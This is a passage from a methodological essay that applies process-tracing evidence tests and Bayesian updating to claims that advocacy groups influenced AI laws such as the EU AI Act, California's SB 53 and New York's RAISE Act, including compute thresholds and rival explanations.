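# Testing claims of influence on AI policy: hoop, smoking-gun and doubly decisive tests

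## What a claim of influence on AI policy says, and what it competes with

Process tracing is a method for judging what caused an outcome in one case from evidence inside that case, such as drafts, dates, meetings and testimony. Political scientists have used it to study revolutions, civil wars and elections. It can also help answer a common question in AI policy, which is whether an outside group, usually a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, got a particular rule into a particular law. Advocates seeking credit say that it did, as do critics trying to show that the group has too much power. The claim is hard to check because nobody can rerun the negotiations over a law such as the European Union's AI Act with one think tank missing and compare the two texts.

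In *Process Tracing*, a survey of how methodologists define the term, Clarke found one requirement they all accept: the study must establish whether the intermediate causal links between some factor and the outcome were present. Clarke adds that the method, unlike standard regression, does not need a large population of cases that all respond to the same cause in the same way. AI laws are not such a population, because there are only a handful and lawmakers copy from one another. New York rewrote its AI law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, so the two states do not count as separate cases.

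Clarke illustrates the method with the US presidential election of 2000, when news organisations declared that Al Gore had won Florida twelve minutes before polls closed in ten western counties that leaned strongly to George W. Bush. John Lott ran a regression and estimated that premature reports had cost Bush between 7,500 and 37,500 votes. Henry Brady instead estimated, step by step, how many voters the reports could have affected. About 379,000 people in those counties meant to vote, and at most 4,200 of them had left it to the last twelve minutes. At most 840 of those heard the news, at most 560 of the 840 favoured Bush, and at most 56 stayed at home because of it. Similarly, a policy memo has influence only if somebody receives it, reads it and puts it in the draft, and would not have written the same thing anyway.

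### The parts of an influence claim

An influence claim is a statement that a named group's action changed a named feature of a policy by a stated route. Written out in full, it looks like this:

> Group G did A. Route R carried A to the people writing policy P. As a result, P has feature F, and without A it would have had F′.

F′ may be a different number, a weaker duty or nothing. The sentence "our research shaped the AI Act" specifies G, indicates A only vaguely, and does not specify R, F or F′. It is almost impossible to refute, because any feature of the Act might be the one the speaker means.

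Influence also comes in three grades, which an invented case can illustrate. Suppose a nonprofit, the Alder Institute, wants a state AI bill to make companies report serious accidents within ten days. In March its director meets the committee's lawyer and leaves a two-page memo. This is contact: the group reached the decision-makers, and a calendar entry is enough to prove it. In April a new draft appears with a ten-day deadline and the memo's definition of "serious accident". This is uptake, because the group's content has entered the official text. Effect is the further claim that the text would have been different without the group. If the lawyer had already pencilled in ten days in February, borrowing the figure from the state's law on data breaches, then Alder had no effect on the deadline. It may still have affected the definition, if the lawyer had no other definition to hand. The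 same memo can therefore have different grades of influence on different features of the bill.

The three grades do not always build on one another. A group that gets a clause deleted has an effect, even if none of its words appear in the law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the backers of the state's 2025 AI law narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", among other things by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A reader who only compared the final text with the opponents' letters would miss that effect.

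Influence is harder to attribute when two groups push for the same thing. Suppose Alder and a rival institute had both sent the lawyer the same definition, and either memo alone would have been enough. The text would have been the same if only one of them had sent it, so by the strict standard neither had an effect, although the pair did. The accurate claim is that they influenced the text jointly. Clarke notes that methodologists disagree about whether a cause has to be necessary or sufficient for its outcome, and in cases like this the disagreement affects who gets the credit.

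### Compute thresholds

Many of the disputed claims concern compute thresholds. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training, set by law to determine which AI models a rule covers. The operations are counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a large model consists mostly of "multiplying big tables of numbers together", as Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and director of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, told a reporter in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. The same article mistakenly gives the American limit as 10^26 operations "per second", but the legal limit applies to the total over the whole of training. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10^26.

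Regulators adopted this measure because of scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance rises predictably with the compute, data and parameters that go into it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call scaling laws the bedrock of compute thresholds, which they describe as simple and clean but imprecise. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", but still favours it as a first filter because it is relatively easy to measure.

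Five measures matter here. Four of them use such a line.

- Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, made developers report to the US government on models above 10^26 operations, as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions.
- The EU AI Act of 2024 has a line at 10^25. Above it, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk.
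- The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning.
- New York's RAISE Act uses 10^26 as well. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
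- The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, contains no compute figure. Under it the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their skill at cyber operations.

### Five claims inside one

Someone who says that a group "shaped the threshold" could mean that the group is the reason for any of five things: the law has a special category of models, compute defines that category, the threshold sits at a particular number, crossing it brings particular duties, or the rule has survived.

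The June 2026 order shows most clearly that a policy can have a category of models without defining it by compute, since it singles out frontier models, as the earlier measures do, but makes no use of compute. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and the European Commission can also place a model there by decision or on the basis of capability evaluations. So a group that persuaded European lawmakers to create the class may have had no part in the choice to use FLOP, or vice versa. The definition can also change between drafts while the number stays the same. Pistillo and Villalobos record that a May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor later vetoed, covered both models above 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size.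 The final version replaced the performance clause with a plain count of operations and a cost of more than 100 million dollars.

The number matters in practice because it determines which models a rule covers. At the end of 2024, by the count that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 and no known model exceeded 10^26. A rule set at the lower threshold applied to most of the leading developers' newest systems, while one set at the higher threshold applied to nothing yet. An argument for using compute as the measure supports neither figure, so a paper that makes only that argument cannot support a claim of influence on the number. Nobody outside government can examine the threshold for the 2026 order, because the benchmarks are classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House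 had not released the testing framework it finalised in August.

Rules with the same threshold can impose different duties. The 2023 order required developers of models above 10^26 to report to the federal government. In California, a developer above the same threshold must publish a transparency report for each new model, and if its yearly revenue exceeds 500 million dollars, it must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. The AI Act's lower threshold brings heavier obligations, including model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident monitoring and cybersecurity. Late bargaining also tends to show in the duties. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an early draft of the June 2026 order asked developers to give the government access to covered models up to 90 days before release. The signed order allows for up to 30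 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and the arrangement is voluntary.

A group that writes up its victories soon after a signing can easily forget to ask whether they will last. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 order on its first day in office, as the legal news site Mondaq notes, so any influence on that text lasted less than fifteen months as federal policy. The figure of 10^26 remained in state law. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces the Act's explanatory preamble, calls Europe's figure of 10^25 "an initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. A group that had no part in choosing that figure could therefore still legitimately claim to have kept it, if it headed off a proposal to change it. The evidence for such a claim would come from later years and different meetings.

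### Credit and capture

Praise and blame for these rules often rest on the same factual claim. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Without the public-interest condition, a claim of capture is an influence claim at the grade of effect. Under this definition, an outcome that suits industry but came about without its influence is not capture.

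The same logic applies to an AI safety group as to a company. An advocate who tells a donor "we won the 10^26 line" and a critic who complains that the group foisted it on regulators agree about what happened. They disagree about whether it was good, which no draft or calendar entry will settle. Their agreement on the facts is weak evidence, because overstating the group's influence gives the advocate an achievement to claim and the critic someone to blame. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture in AI debates, particularly when companies make accusations that seem to serve their own interests.

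Interested parties can also understate influence. Aguirre's institute campaigned for Senate Bill 1047 and for AI safety rules elsewhere, yet he told the reporter that the FLOP figure was the best available measure "by general consensus". That may well be accurate, but it is also what one would expect an advocate to say while a bill is pending, since a rule wins more support when it seems like common sense than when it seems like one organisation's project. A group may describe its role differently to lawmakers than to donors.

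### Rival explanations and their traces

A rival explanation is another account of why the policy has a given feature. Five rivals apply to almost any AI rule: officials already held the view behind it, companies wanted it, experts had converged on it, an event or a model release forced it, or other advocates brought it about. Some rivals rule out the influence claim, while others can be true alongside it. Each would leave its own kind of trace, and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera devised four tests for judging how much a given trace should count.

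If officials already held the view, a government document from before the group's action should contain the feature. The 2026 order has one such precedent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, under a process that began in the Biden administration. A group that claims to have brought pre-release testing to Washington with a campaign in the spring of 2026 therefore acted too late to have done so. It could still claim a narrower feature, such as the 30-day window. It could also reply that officials got the idea from the group years earlier. That may be true, but it is a different claim, with a different action and date, and needs its own evidence.

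Company influence is the explanation whose mechanisms have been described in the most detail. Wei and colleagues list 15 ways that industry can influence policy. They include familiar ones, such as lobbying, donations and hiring former officials, and less visible ones, such as paying for academic research, overloading regulators with information, and moving in the same social circles as the people who write the rules. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Agenda-setting came up as an important mechanism in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. The interviewer had shown the experts a table of mechanisms, and the counts reflect the experts' beliefs, not how often any mechanism changed a text. Most of the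 interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The interviews help show what a rule would look like if companies had got their way. A former congressional staffer suggested that large firms may want to write their existing practices into law, which spares them new costs and obliges competitors to catch up. In that case, a company policy would have the same content as the later legal duty. California legislators wrote in the findings of Senate Bill 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice, so the duty to publish a framework fits the company explanation fairly well. A low compute threshold would be harder to explain this way, since interviewees described industry attempts to raise the AI Act's thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Public endorsements are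 poor evidence either way, because Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A marked-up draft or a private letter to the committee would be better evidence.

If experts had converged on a policy independently, people with no tie to the group would have recommended it in print before the decision. The record for compute thresholds is mixed. The work on scaling laws dates from 2020 and gave everyone the same technical starting point. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought the FLOP measure was already growing obsolete, but accepted that it had emerged "in good faith" ahead of the Biden order. However, Heim and Koessler still found the academic literature on the subject scarce when they published *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), months after that order. The computer scientist Sara Hooker saw "no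 clear scientific support" for such measures as a proxy for risk. If there was a consensus in 2023, it was among a fairly small circle, where a single active group might matter.

The findings in California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly commend the principles of an expert working group that the governor had convened. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It came out in June 2025, after 10^26 had already appeared in the Biden order and in the vetoed bill, so it may have helped the idea of a threshold survive but cannot be the origin of the figure. The listed reviewers of its draft include staff of AI governance research groups, among them the Center for Governance of AI. Where experts and advocates overlap like this, the experts' influence may be the means by which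 an advocacy group affected the policy rather than a competing explanation.

When an event forces a rule, the rule follows soon after and its text addresses what happened. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. The executive order followed in June and covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. Mondaq names new frontier models as the catalyst for the order. This is a strong rival to any claim that advocacy made the administration act when it did or choose cybersecurity as the subject. It explains the details much less well, because nothing about a model that finds software flaws requires a 30-day window or gives the decision to the NSA. Somebody had to propose those things. An event can cause an order to be issued while a group causes a particular clause to be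 included.

The last rival explanation is that other advocates, possibly in another place, deserve the credit. The evidence for it is matching language in an earlier text that the group had no hand in. For example, the New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendment has the same definition of a frontier model as California's Senate Bill 53 and the same revenue test of 500 million dollars. Its legislative finding on voluntary company frameworks also repeats California's almost word for word, with "disclosures" where California has "reporting". Whoever got those passages into California's law has a better claim to credit for them than anyone who lobbied in Albany. A New York group would do better to look for its influence in the provisions that differ, such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

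## The four tests and the logic behind them

Van Evera's four tests, set out in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), grade evidence by its certainty and its uniqueness. Certainty is how likely an investigator is to find the evidence if the claim is true, and uniqueness is how unlikely the investigator is to find it if the claim is false. The absence of a document from the drafting of a law counts heavily against an influence claim if the document would almost certainly exist were the claim true, and its presence counts heavily in favour if it would almost never exist were the claim false.

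| | Low uniqueness | High uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Hoop test. Passing keeps the claim alive; failing nearly eliminates it. | Doubly decisive test. Passing confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals; failing eliminates the claim. |
| Low certainty | Straw-in-the-wind test. Passing raises belief slightly; failing lowers it slightly. | Smoking-gun test. Passing strongly confirms the claim; failing weakens it only a little. |

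A claim passes a test if the investigator finds the evidence the test requires, and fails if the investigator looks in the right place and does not find it.

One claim about the Alder Institute, the invented nonprofit that wanted companies to report serious AI accidents within ten days, is that the ten-day deadline in the April draft came from its memo. This is a claim of uptake. If it is true, the lawyer must have had the memo before the deadline first appeared in a draft, so checking when the memo arrived is a hoop test. A later arrival rules out the claim, but an arrival in time only puts Alder in the same position as everyone else who had written to the committee by then.

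Now suppose that Alder's memo cites a section of the state's data-breach law that does not exist, and that the April draft cites the same section in the sentence that sets the deadline. The shared error is a smoking gun, because a lawyer working from the statute book would be very unlikely to make the same mistake. But a careful lawyer would have corrected the citation, so the investigator learns very little from a draft without the error. The March meeting in the lawyer's calendar is only a straw in the wind. It proves contact, but committee lawyers meet many people without using their ideas, and can also pick up ideas without a meeting. A doubly decisive test would need something like a complete drafting log that records the source of every clause. The claim is right if Alder is listed as the source of the deadline, and wrong if the breach law is.

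### From Van Evera to Mahoney

Most political scientists encountered the tests through *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011), an article written for teachers. It adapts a 2010 chapter by Andrew Bennett, who had rearranged Van Evera's categories by whether passing a test is necessary or sufficient for accepting the claim. Passing a hoop test is necessary but not sufficient, passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient but not necessary, passing a doubly decisive test is both, and passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither.

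Collier's version of the grid also shows how each result affects rival explanations. If a claim passes a hoop test, its rivals become somewhat less plausible, and if it passes a smoking-gun test, they become substantially less plausible. If it fails either test, the rivals become somewhat more plausible, and if it fails a doubly decisive test, they become substantially more plausible. These entries assume that evidence for one explanation is evidence against the others, which is often untrue in AI policy.

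"Necessary" and "sufficient" are also stronger words than real evidence can support. A memo that seems to have arrived too late may have had an earlier version that nobody kept, and the lawyer could have misdated a file. Collier concedes that it is hard to eliminate a hypothesis for good in social science. It is best to treat necessity and sufficiency as ideals that a very good test approaches. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, treats them this way and asks what makes one hoop or smoking-gun test stronger than another.

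Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head. The prime suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable for inside information. Simpson carried a possible murder weapon, so the case against him passes a hoop test, but so would a case against anyone else with a heavy stick. The most useful clue, the stable boy's supper, shows that whether evidence is a smoking gun depends on the claim being tested. Somebody had drugged the boy with opium, using curried mutton to hide the taste, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry. The supper is therefore a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began in the household, but only a hoop test for the claim that Simpson killed Straker, which fails it.

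Straker also had an unusual surgical knife with him. If it is extraordinarily odd for a trainer to carry such a knife, it proves that he meant to harm the horse. If it is only a little odd, the knife is a straw in the wind. Collier leaves this open because the answer depends on what the investigator already knows about trainers and knives. The same difficulty arises when a phrase appears in both a think tank's memo and a bill. It looks like a smoking gun to a reader who has never seen it before, but a lawyer who knows it from a dozen other statutes would give it little weight.

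No single clue in the story is doubly decisive. Holmes rules out Simpson, then rules out Straker himself, who could not have shattered his own skull, and is left with the horse, which kicked when Straker tried to injure it. Collier counts the whole chain as one doubly decisive test assembled from weaker ones, and cites Bennett's remark that single tests of this strength are rare in social science. The methodologist Ingo Rohlfing has criticised the category itself. Elimination works for Holmes because the story has a short list of suspects. Dozens of staff members, companies and advocates may have shaped an AI bill, so ruling out the four best-known does not show that a fifth was responsible.

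### How far a result should move belief

The grid gives the direction in which each result should move belief. The size of the move comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Write C for the claim and E for the evidence:

> P(C given E) = P(C) × P(E if C is true) ÷ [P(C) × P(E if C is true) + P(C is false) × P(E if C is false)]

P(C) is the starting belief, before anyone looks for the evidence. P(E if C is true) is the evidence's certainty. P(E if C is false) is the chance of a false alarm, which is low when uniqueness is high. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of a book by Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, likewise bases updating on how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, how unique it is to the hypothesis, and what one knew beforehand.

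Suppose an investigator starts 30% confident in a claim and runs a hoop test. The evidence would turn up 95% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true, and 285 of those would have the evidence. Of the 700 false claims, 350 would have it too. So 635 claims would pass, of which 285 (45%) would be true. Of the 365 that would fail, only 15 (4%) would be true.

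The same calculation for all four tests, with illustrative numbers and the same start of 30%, gives:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 87% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 95% | 2% |
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 39% | 22% |

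Smoking-gun evidence is probably missing even when the claim is true, but finding it strongly supports the claim, because a true claim is 15 times as likely to produce it as a false one (0.30 ÷ 0.02). For the hoop test the ratio is only 1.9. The table departs slightly from Collier's grid, in which failing a smoking-gun test weakens a claim somewhat more than failing a straw-in-the-wind test. With the table's numbers, the two failures weaken a claim about equally.

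A hoop test for a claim is also a smoking-gun test for its denial. The absence of the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is false (0.50) as if it is true (0.05), so an investigator trying to prove that a group did *not* influence a law should look for evidence that influence would probably have left and check whether it is missing. But whether a failure "nearly eliminates" a claim depends on the starting belief. Someone who was 90% confident before the same hoop test would still be 47% confident after a failure, and would reasonably want to check whether the missing document had been lost.

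Evidence that fits a claim can lower belief in it. Suppose an advocacy group says it won a clause, and several large AI companies publicly welcome that clause. The chance of such a welcome might be 50% if the group did win the clause, but 80% if the companies had more to do with it than the group did. A 30% belief in the group's claim would then fall to 21%.

The formula also works backwards, as a check on people's reasoning. If learning of a single meeting raises someone's confidence in a claim from 30% to 90%, they must think the meeting was 21 times as likely to happen if the claim was true as if it was false, and very few meetings in a legislature are such strong evidence.

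### What makes a test hard

Mahoney argues, against a common view, that passing a hoop test can support a claim. The rarer the required condition, the more support a pass gives, and a condition that every case meets gives none.

Mahoney's example comes from work by Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who claimed that women in Kerala, a state in southern India, had relatively high status. Nobody can observe status directly, but where women have high status, one would expect them to be fairly literate and to live fairly long. When Drèze and Sen wrote, India as a whole did badly on both measures and so failed the test, while Kerala passed. Because few places that poor did well on either measure, passing made the claim about Kerala much more likely to be true.

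In the formula, a rare condition means a low chance of the evidence if the claim is false. If the hoop test's certainty stays at 0.95 but the false-alarm chance falls from 0.50 to 0.10, a pass raises a 30% belief to 80% instead of 45%. For Alder, the easy hoop is that the memo arrived before the April draft, which may be true of forty other submissions. A harder one is that the memo proposed a ten-day deadline before anyone else had proposed any deadline. The claim has to meet the first condition, and also the second if Alder says it originated the idea, but only meeting the second strengthens the claim much.

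Smoking-gun tests vary in a similar way. Most writers hold that failing one weakens a claim only slightly, but Mahoney points out that some smoking guns are common, and that the absence of a common one is evidence against the claim. Drèze and Sen considered whether people in Kerala ate few calories. Good data on diet did not exist, but widespread severe undernutrition would have shown that they did. Severe undernutrition was common across India, yet Kerala had comparatively little of it, which weighed heavily against the hypothesis. Suppose that a bill's sponsor usually thanks by name the groups whose text ends up in a bill. The chance of an acknowledgment if the claim is true might then be 0.70 instead of 0.30. If the sponsor's speech leaves Alder out, a 30% belief in the claim drops to 12%, nearly three times the fall shown in the table for an ordinary smoking gun.

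Mahoney also explains that each test gets its force from combining a fact from the case with a generalisation from outside it. The false citation in Alder's memo proves copying only because lawyers do not independently invent the same nonexistent section. If the generalisation holds only most of the time, the hoop or smoking-gun test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. If the generalisation is wrong, the conclusion can be badly wrong too, and no amount of archival work will reveal the mistake. An outsider who does not know how a committee drafts its bills is at real risk of making this mistake.

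So far Alder's claim has been about uptake. Effect is harder to test, because it concerns what would have happened without the memo, and no document records that directly. Mahoney's approach is to break the route into steps and reason about each one. If the definition of "serious accident" could reach the final law only through the April draft, and the lawyer who put it in the draft could have taken it only from the memo, then without the memo the law would not have had it. Neither step is certain, but each is easier to investigate than the whole claim because its events are closer together.

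The same reasoning can also disprove a claim. Suppose the committee's chair decided on a ten-day deadline without ever hearing of Alder, and the chair's insistence was enough to get it into the law. Then the memo was not necessary for the deadline, however closely the wording matches. A claim of effect therefore needs a stated route, because without one there are no steps to check.

### Rivals that can both be true

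To estimate how likely the evidence would be if a claim were false, an investigator has to consider what else could have produced the result. Support for a rival explanation necessarily counts against the claim only if the two cannot both be true, but investigators often take the leading rival and count every point in its favour against the claim. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare in social science research", yet found that the existing guides to process tracing gave explicit advice only for these. Zaks then reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda Crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France, and showed that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions if the hypotheses could be related in other ways.

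Zaks distinguishes four relations. Collier (2011) defines three of them in *Teaching Process Tracing*, a set of exercises that drew on an earlier version of the framework. AI policy has plausible examples of all four.

Two explanations are mutually exclusive when accepting one means rejecting the other. For example, one claim is that a campaign in the spring of 2026 brought pre-release testing to Washington. The rival explanation is that the government's earlier testing agreements with developers had already done so, which rules out the claim about the campaign.

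Coincident explanations operate independently, and each contributes to the result. For example, California requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. One legislator might have supported this rule because the main companies already had such frameworks and would find it cheap to comply. Another might have supported it because a safety group had warned that companies could drop a voluntary promise. If an email from a company then proves that the first legislator acted for that reason, the claim about the safety group is no more or less likely than before, because the email doesn't test it.

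When explanations are congruent, the causes interact to produce the result. For example, Claude Mythos Preview may have hurried officials into the June 2026 order, and they may have taken a clause from a proposal that some group had already written. If so, officials would not have issued the order without the model, and the clause would have been different without the proposal. Evidence that the model alarmed the White House does not weaken the group's claim, and may strengthen it by explaining why officials were suddenly looking for text.

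The 2017 framework also covers inclusive rivals, which, in the ordinary sense of "inclusive", would be two accounts where one contains the other. For example, someone might credit California's 2025 law to the governor's expert working group or to the researchers who reviewed its draft report. If the reviewers influenced the law through the report, the first account contains the second. Proof that legislators relied on the report would then confirm one step in the reviewers' claim.

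Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a safety group affected a clause and suspects that companies may have done so too. The investigator starts with a 20% belief that only the group had an effect, 40% that only the companies did, 10% that both did, and 30% that neither did. Belief in the group's claim is therefore 20% plus 10%, or 30%. The investigator then finds a company's letter asking for the clause. Such a letter has a 90% chance of existing if companies had an effect and a 30% chance if they did not. Updating all four possibilities raises belief in company influence from 50% to 75%, but lowers belief in the group's claim only from 30% to 25%.

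An investigator who treated the two explanations as mutually exclusive, starting with 30% for the group and 70% for the companies, would have lowered the group's probability to 12.5%. The letter would have seemed to be strong evidence against the group's influence, when it was almost irrelevant. Critics who want to show that industry wrote a rule can make this error against a safety group, and the group's supporters can make it in its favor.

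Belief in the group's claim still falls a little when the investigator allows for both, because in the starting figures company influence is less likely where the group had an effect (one chance in three) than where it had none (four in seven). *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity* (2022), a paper in the philosophy of science, defends the general point that hypotheses consistent with each other can still compete to varying degrees, either directly or through the evidence.

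Splitting the question into four possibilities follows a suggestion from the Bayesian side of the debate. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) responded to Zaks's criticisms by separating causes from hypotheses. Two causes may act together, but "only the first", "only the second" and "both" are different hypotheses, and only one of them can be true. This seems right, and it lets the formula handle any kind of relation between causes. Zaks replied that the procedure is harder than it looks, because nobody can be sure that the list of hypotheses is complete, and "both" can mean many things. A group and a company might have lobbied separately or drafted a letter together, or one might have funded the other, and each of these would leave different evidence.

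### Whether the four labels are worth keeping

Certainty and uniqueness both vary smoothly from zero to one, and no natural line separates high from low. Suppose the evidence has a 75% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false. Passing this test raises a 30% belief in the claim to 56%, and failing lowers it to 12.5%. The test is too strong to be a straw in the wind, too balanced to be a hoop or a smoking gun, and far from doubly decisive. The labels can also mislead within a category, since the hard hoop test that raises belief to 80% has more in common with a smoking gun than with the easy hoop test that raises it to 45%.

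Collier had already called the distinctions "a useful heuristic" and warned against taking them rigidly. In a 2019 addendum, he endorsed the work of Humphreys and Jacobs, who turned the two yes-or-no questions into continuous scales. Fairfield and Charman (2017) went further and dropped the tests in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*. Tasha Fairfield's earlier study of how governments in unequal democracies tax economic elites had an appendix that sorted the evidence by test. Fairfield and Charman rewrote that appendix with explicit probabilities, which they considered a more appropriate foundation.

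The objection is correct about how to weigh evidence. Once an investigator has a document and can estimate how likely it would be to exist if the claim were true and if it were false, the label adds nothing. But at the start of a case, the investigator has only a claim and limited time, and the labels help in deciding what to look for. Looking for a hoop means working out what must exist if the claim is true and checking whether it does. Looking for a smoking gun means searching other files for something that only this group could have left behind. The labels also show which result would matter, so a hoop test is worth running when the investigator suspects that a claim is false, and a smoking-gun test when the investigator hopes to prove it.

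Some methodologists have tried to keep both the scale and the names. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing* (Barrenechea and Mahoney, 2019) treats hoop tests and smoking-gun tests as zones in a continuous space, where the names are useful even without sharp boundaries. Labels also make an argument easier to criticise. An advocate who calls a meeting a smoking gun is claiming that it would have been very unlikely to take place if the group had had no influence, and a sceptic can ask how many other groups the same official met that week. Fairfield (2015) wrote that the recent literature had suggested making process tracing more transparent by using Van Evera's tests explicitly or by using Bayesian logic.

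Using numbers can make weak evidence look strong. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concluded that Bayesian process tracing in its current state "introduces more bias than it corrects for" on numerous dimensions. In a 2021 follow-up, Zaks tried the method on an invented murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. Adam's car was seen near the scene, a restaurant receipt placed Bertrand elsewhere, and Bertrand had left a voicemail asking the victim to go to an office near the scene. Zaks gave equal starting weight to three hypotheses (Adam alone, Bertrand alone, or Bertrand luring the victim to Adam) and chose seemingly conservative probabilities. The formula gave a 92% chance that the two men had colluded, although nothing in the evidence connected them with each other or with the killing.

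That 92% depends heavily on the voicemail, to which Zaks had given a 60% chance under collusion and a 5% chance if Adam acted alone. Lowering the 60% to 20%, which is no less reasonable, reduces the chance of collusion to 80%. Zaks also found that some of the chances had no single value. The chance that Bertrand would have a restaurant receipt if he were the killer depends on whether he planned the crime and thought of lending someone his credit card. Similarly, what a missing calendar entry indicates depends on whether the office records informal calls.

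Defenders of the formal approach can reply that people who avoid numbers make the same guesses without showing them. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but not to treat them as precise. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, welcomed Fairfield and Charman's later book as the first comprehensive approach to formal Bayesian process tracing, so researchers who want to do the full calculation now have a guide. For most influence claims, it is more useful to try a range of values and see whether the conclusion holds. In the table, passing the smoking-gun test raises a 30% belief to 87% if the false-alarm chance is 2%. If that chance is really 10%, the belief rises only to 56%, and few people reading a committee's papers could tell whether 2% or 10% was right.

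## Hoop tests: what would disconfirm influence on the EU AI Act

Hoop tests, which can nearly eliminate a claim but seldom prove one, suit the European Union's AI Act because its text went through many dated versions. Several are public, so an investigator can check whether a group's request came before the passage it supposedly produced. Two claims are worth checking this way. The first is that AI safety groups, above all the Future of Life Institute, got general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT) into the Act. The second is that such groups shaped the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

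The institute's own statements are vaguer than either claim. The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) calls the Act a milestone "that we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work". Its policy chapter describes a website and a newsletter about the Act, but names no article that the institute changed. In recommendations to the next European Commission, the Future of Life Institute (2024) credited itself with "a central role in deliberations" on how the Act treats risks from AI. This claims at least contact, and perhaps more. Neither statement mentions compute. Before testing for influence, an investigator has to specify which feature of the Act the institute supposedly influenced and by what route. If the claim then fails the test, the failure counts against the investigator's version, which the institute may never have made.

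### Five hoops

If a group's request changed a law, the request must have passed through each stage between the group and the final text, so each stage provides a hoop test.

1. **The request came before the change.** A paper's publication date is only the latest possible date for the request, because officials may have seen a draft.
2. **It reached someone who could alter the text.** In Brussels that person changes as a bill advances. A memo to a member of the European Parliament is of little use while national governments are redrafting the article among themselves.
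3. **It was specific enough to match.** "Regulate powerful AI" matches almost any version of the Act, whereas "set the line at 10^24" matches very few.
4. **The text moved towards it.** The comparison is between the last version before the request and the first one after it.
5. **The match survived to the final law.** A claim about a draft can skip this hoop, but a claim about the Act cannot.

Passing all five hoops does not show that a group had an effect. The fourth and fifth also need adjusting for two kinds of influence. If a group says it protected a clause, the text need not have changed, but a serious proposal to remove the clause must have failed. In bargaining, a group can move a number towards its request without getting the exact figure, so the test should require only that the text moved in the right direction.

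### The versions of the text

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Council of member state governments and the elected Parliament each adopt a position on the draft. The three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency rotates between countries every six months, and the country holding it writes the Council's compromise drafts.

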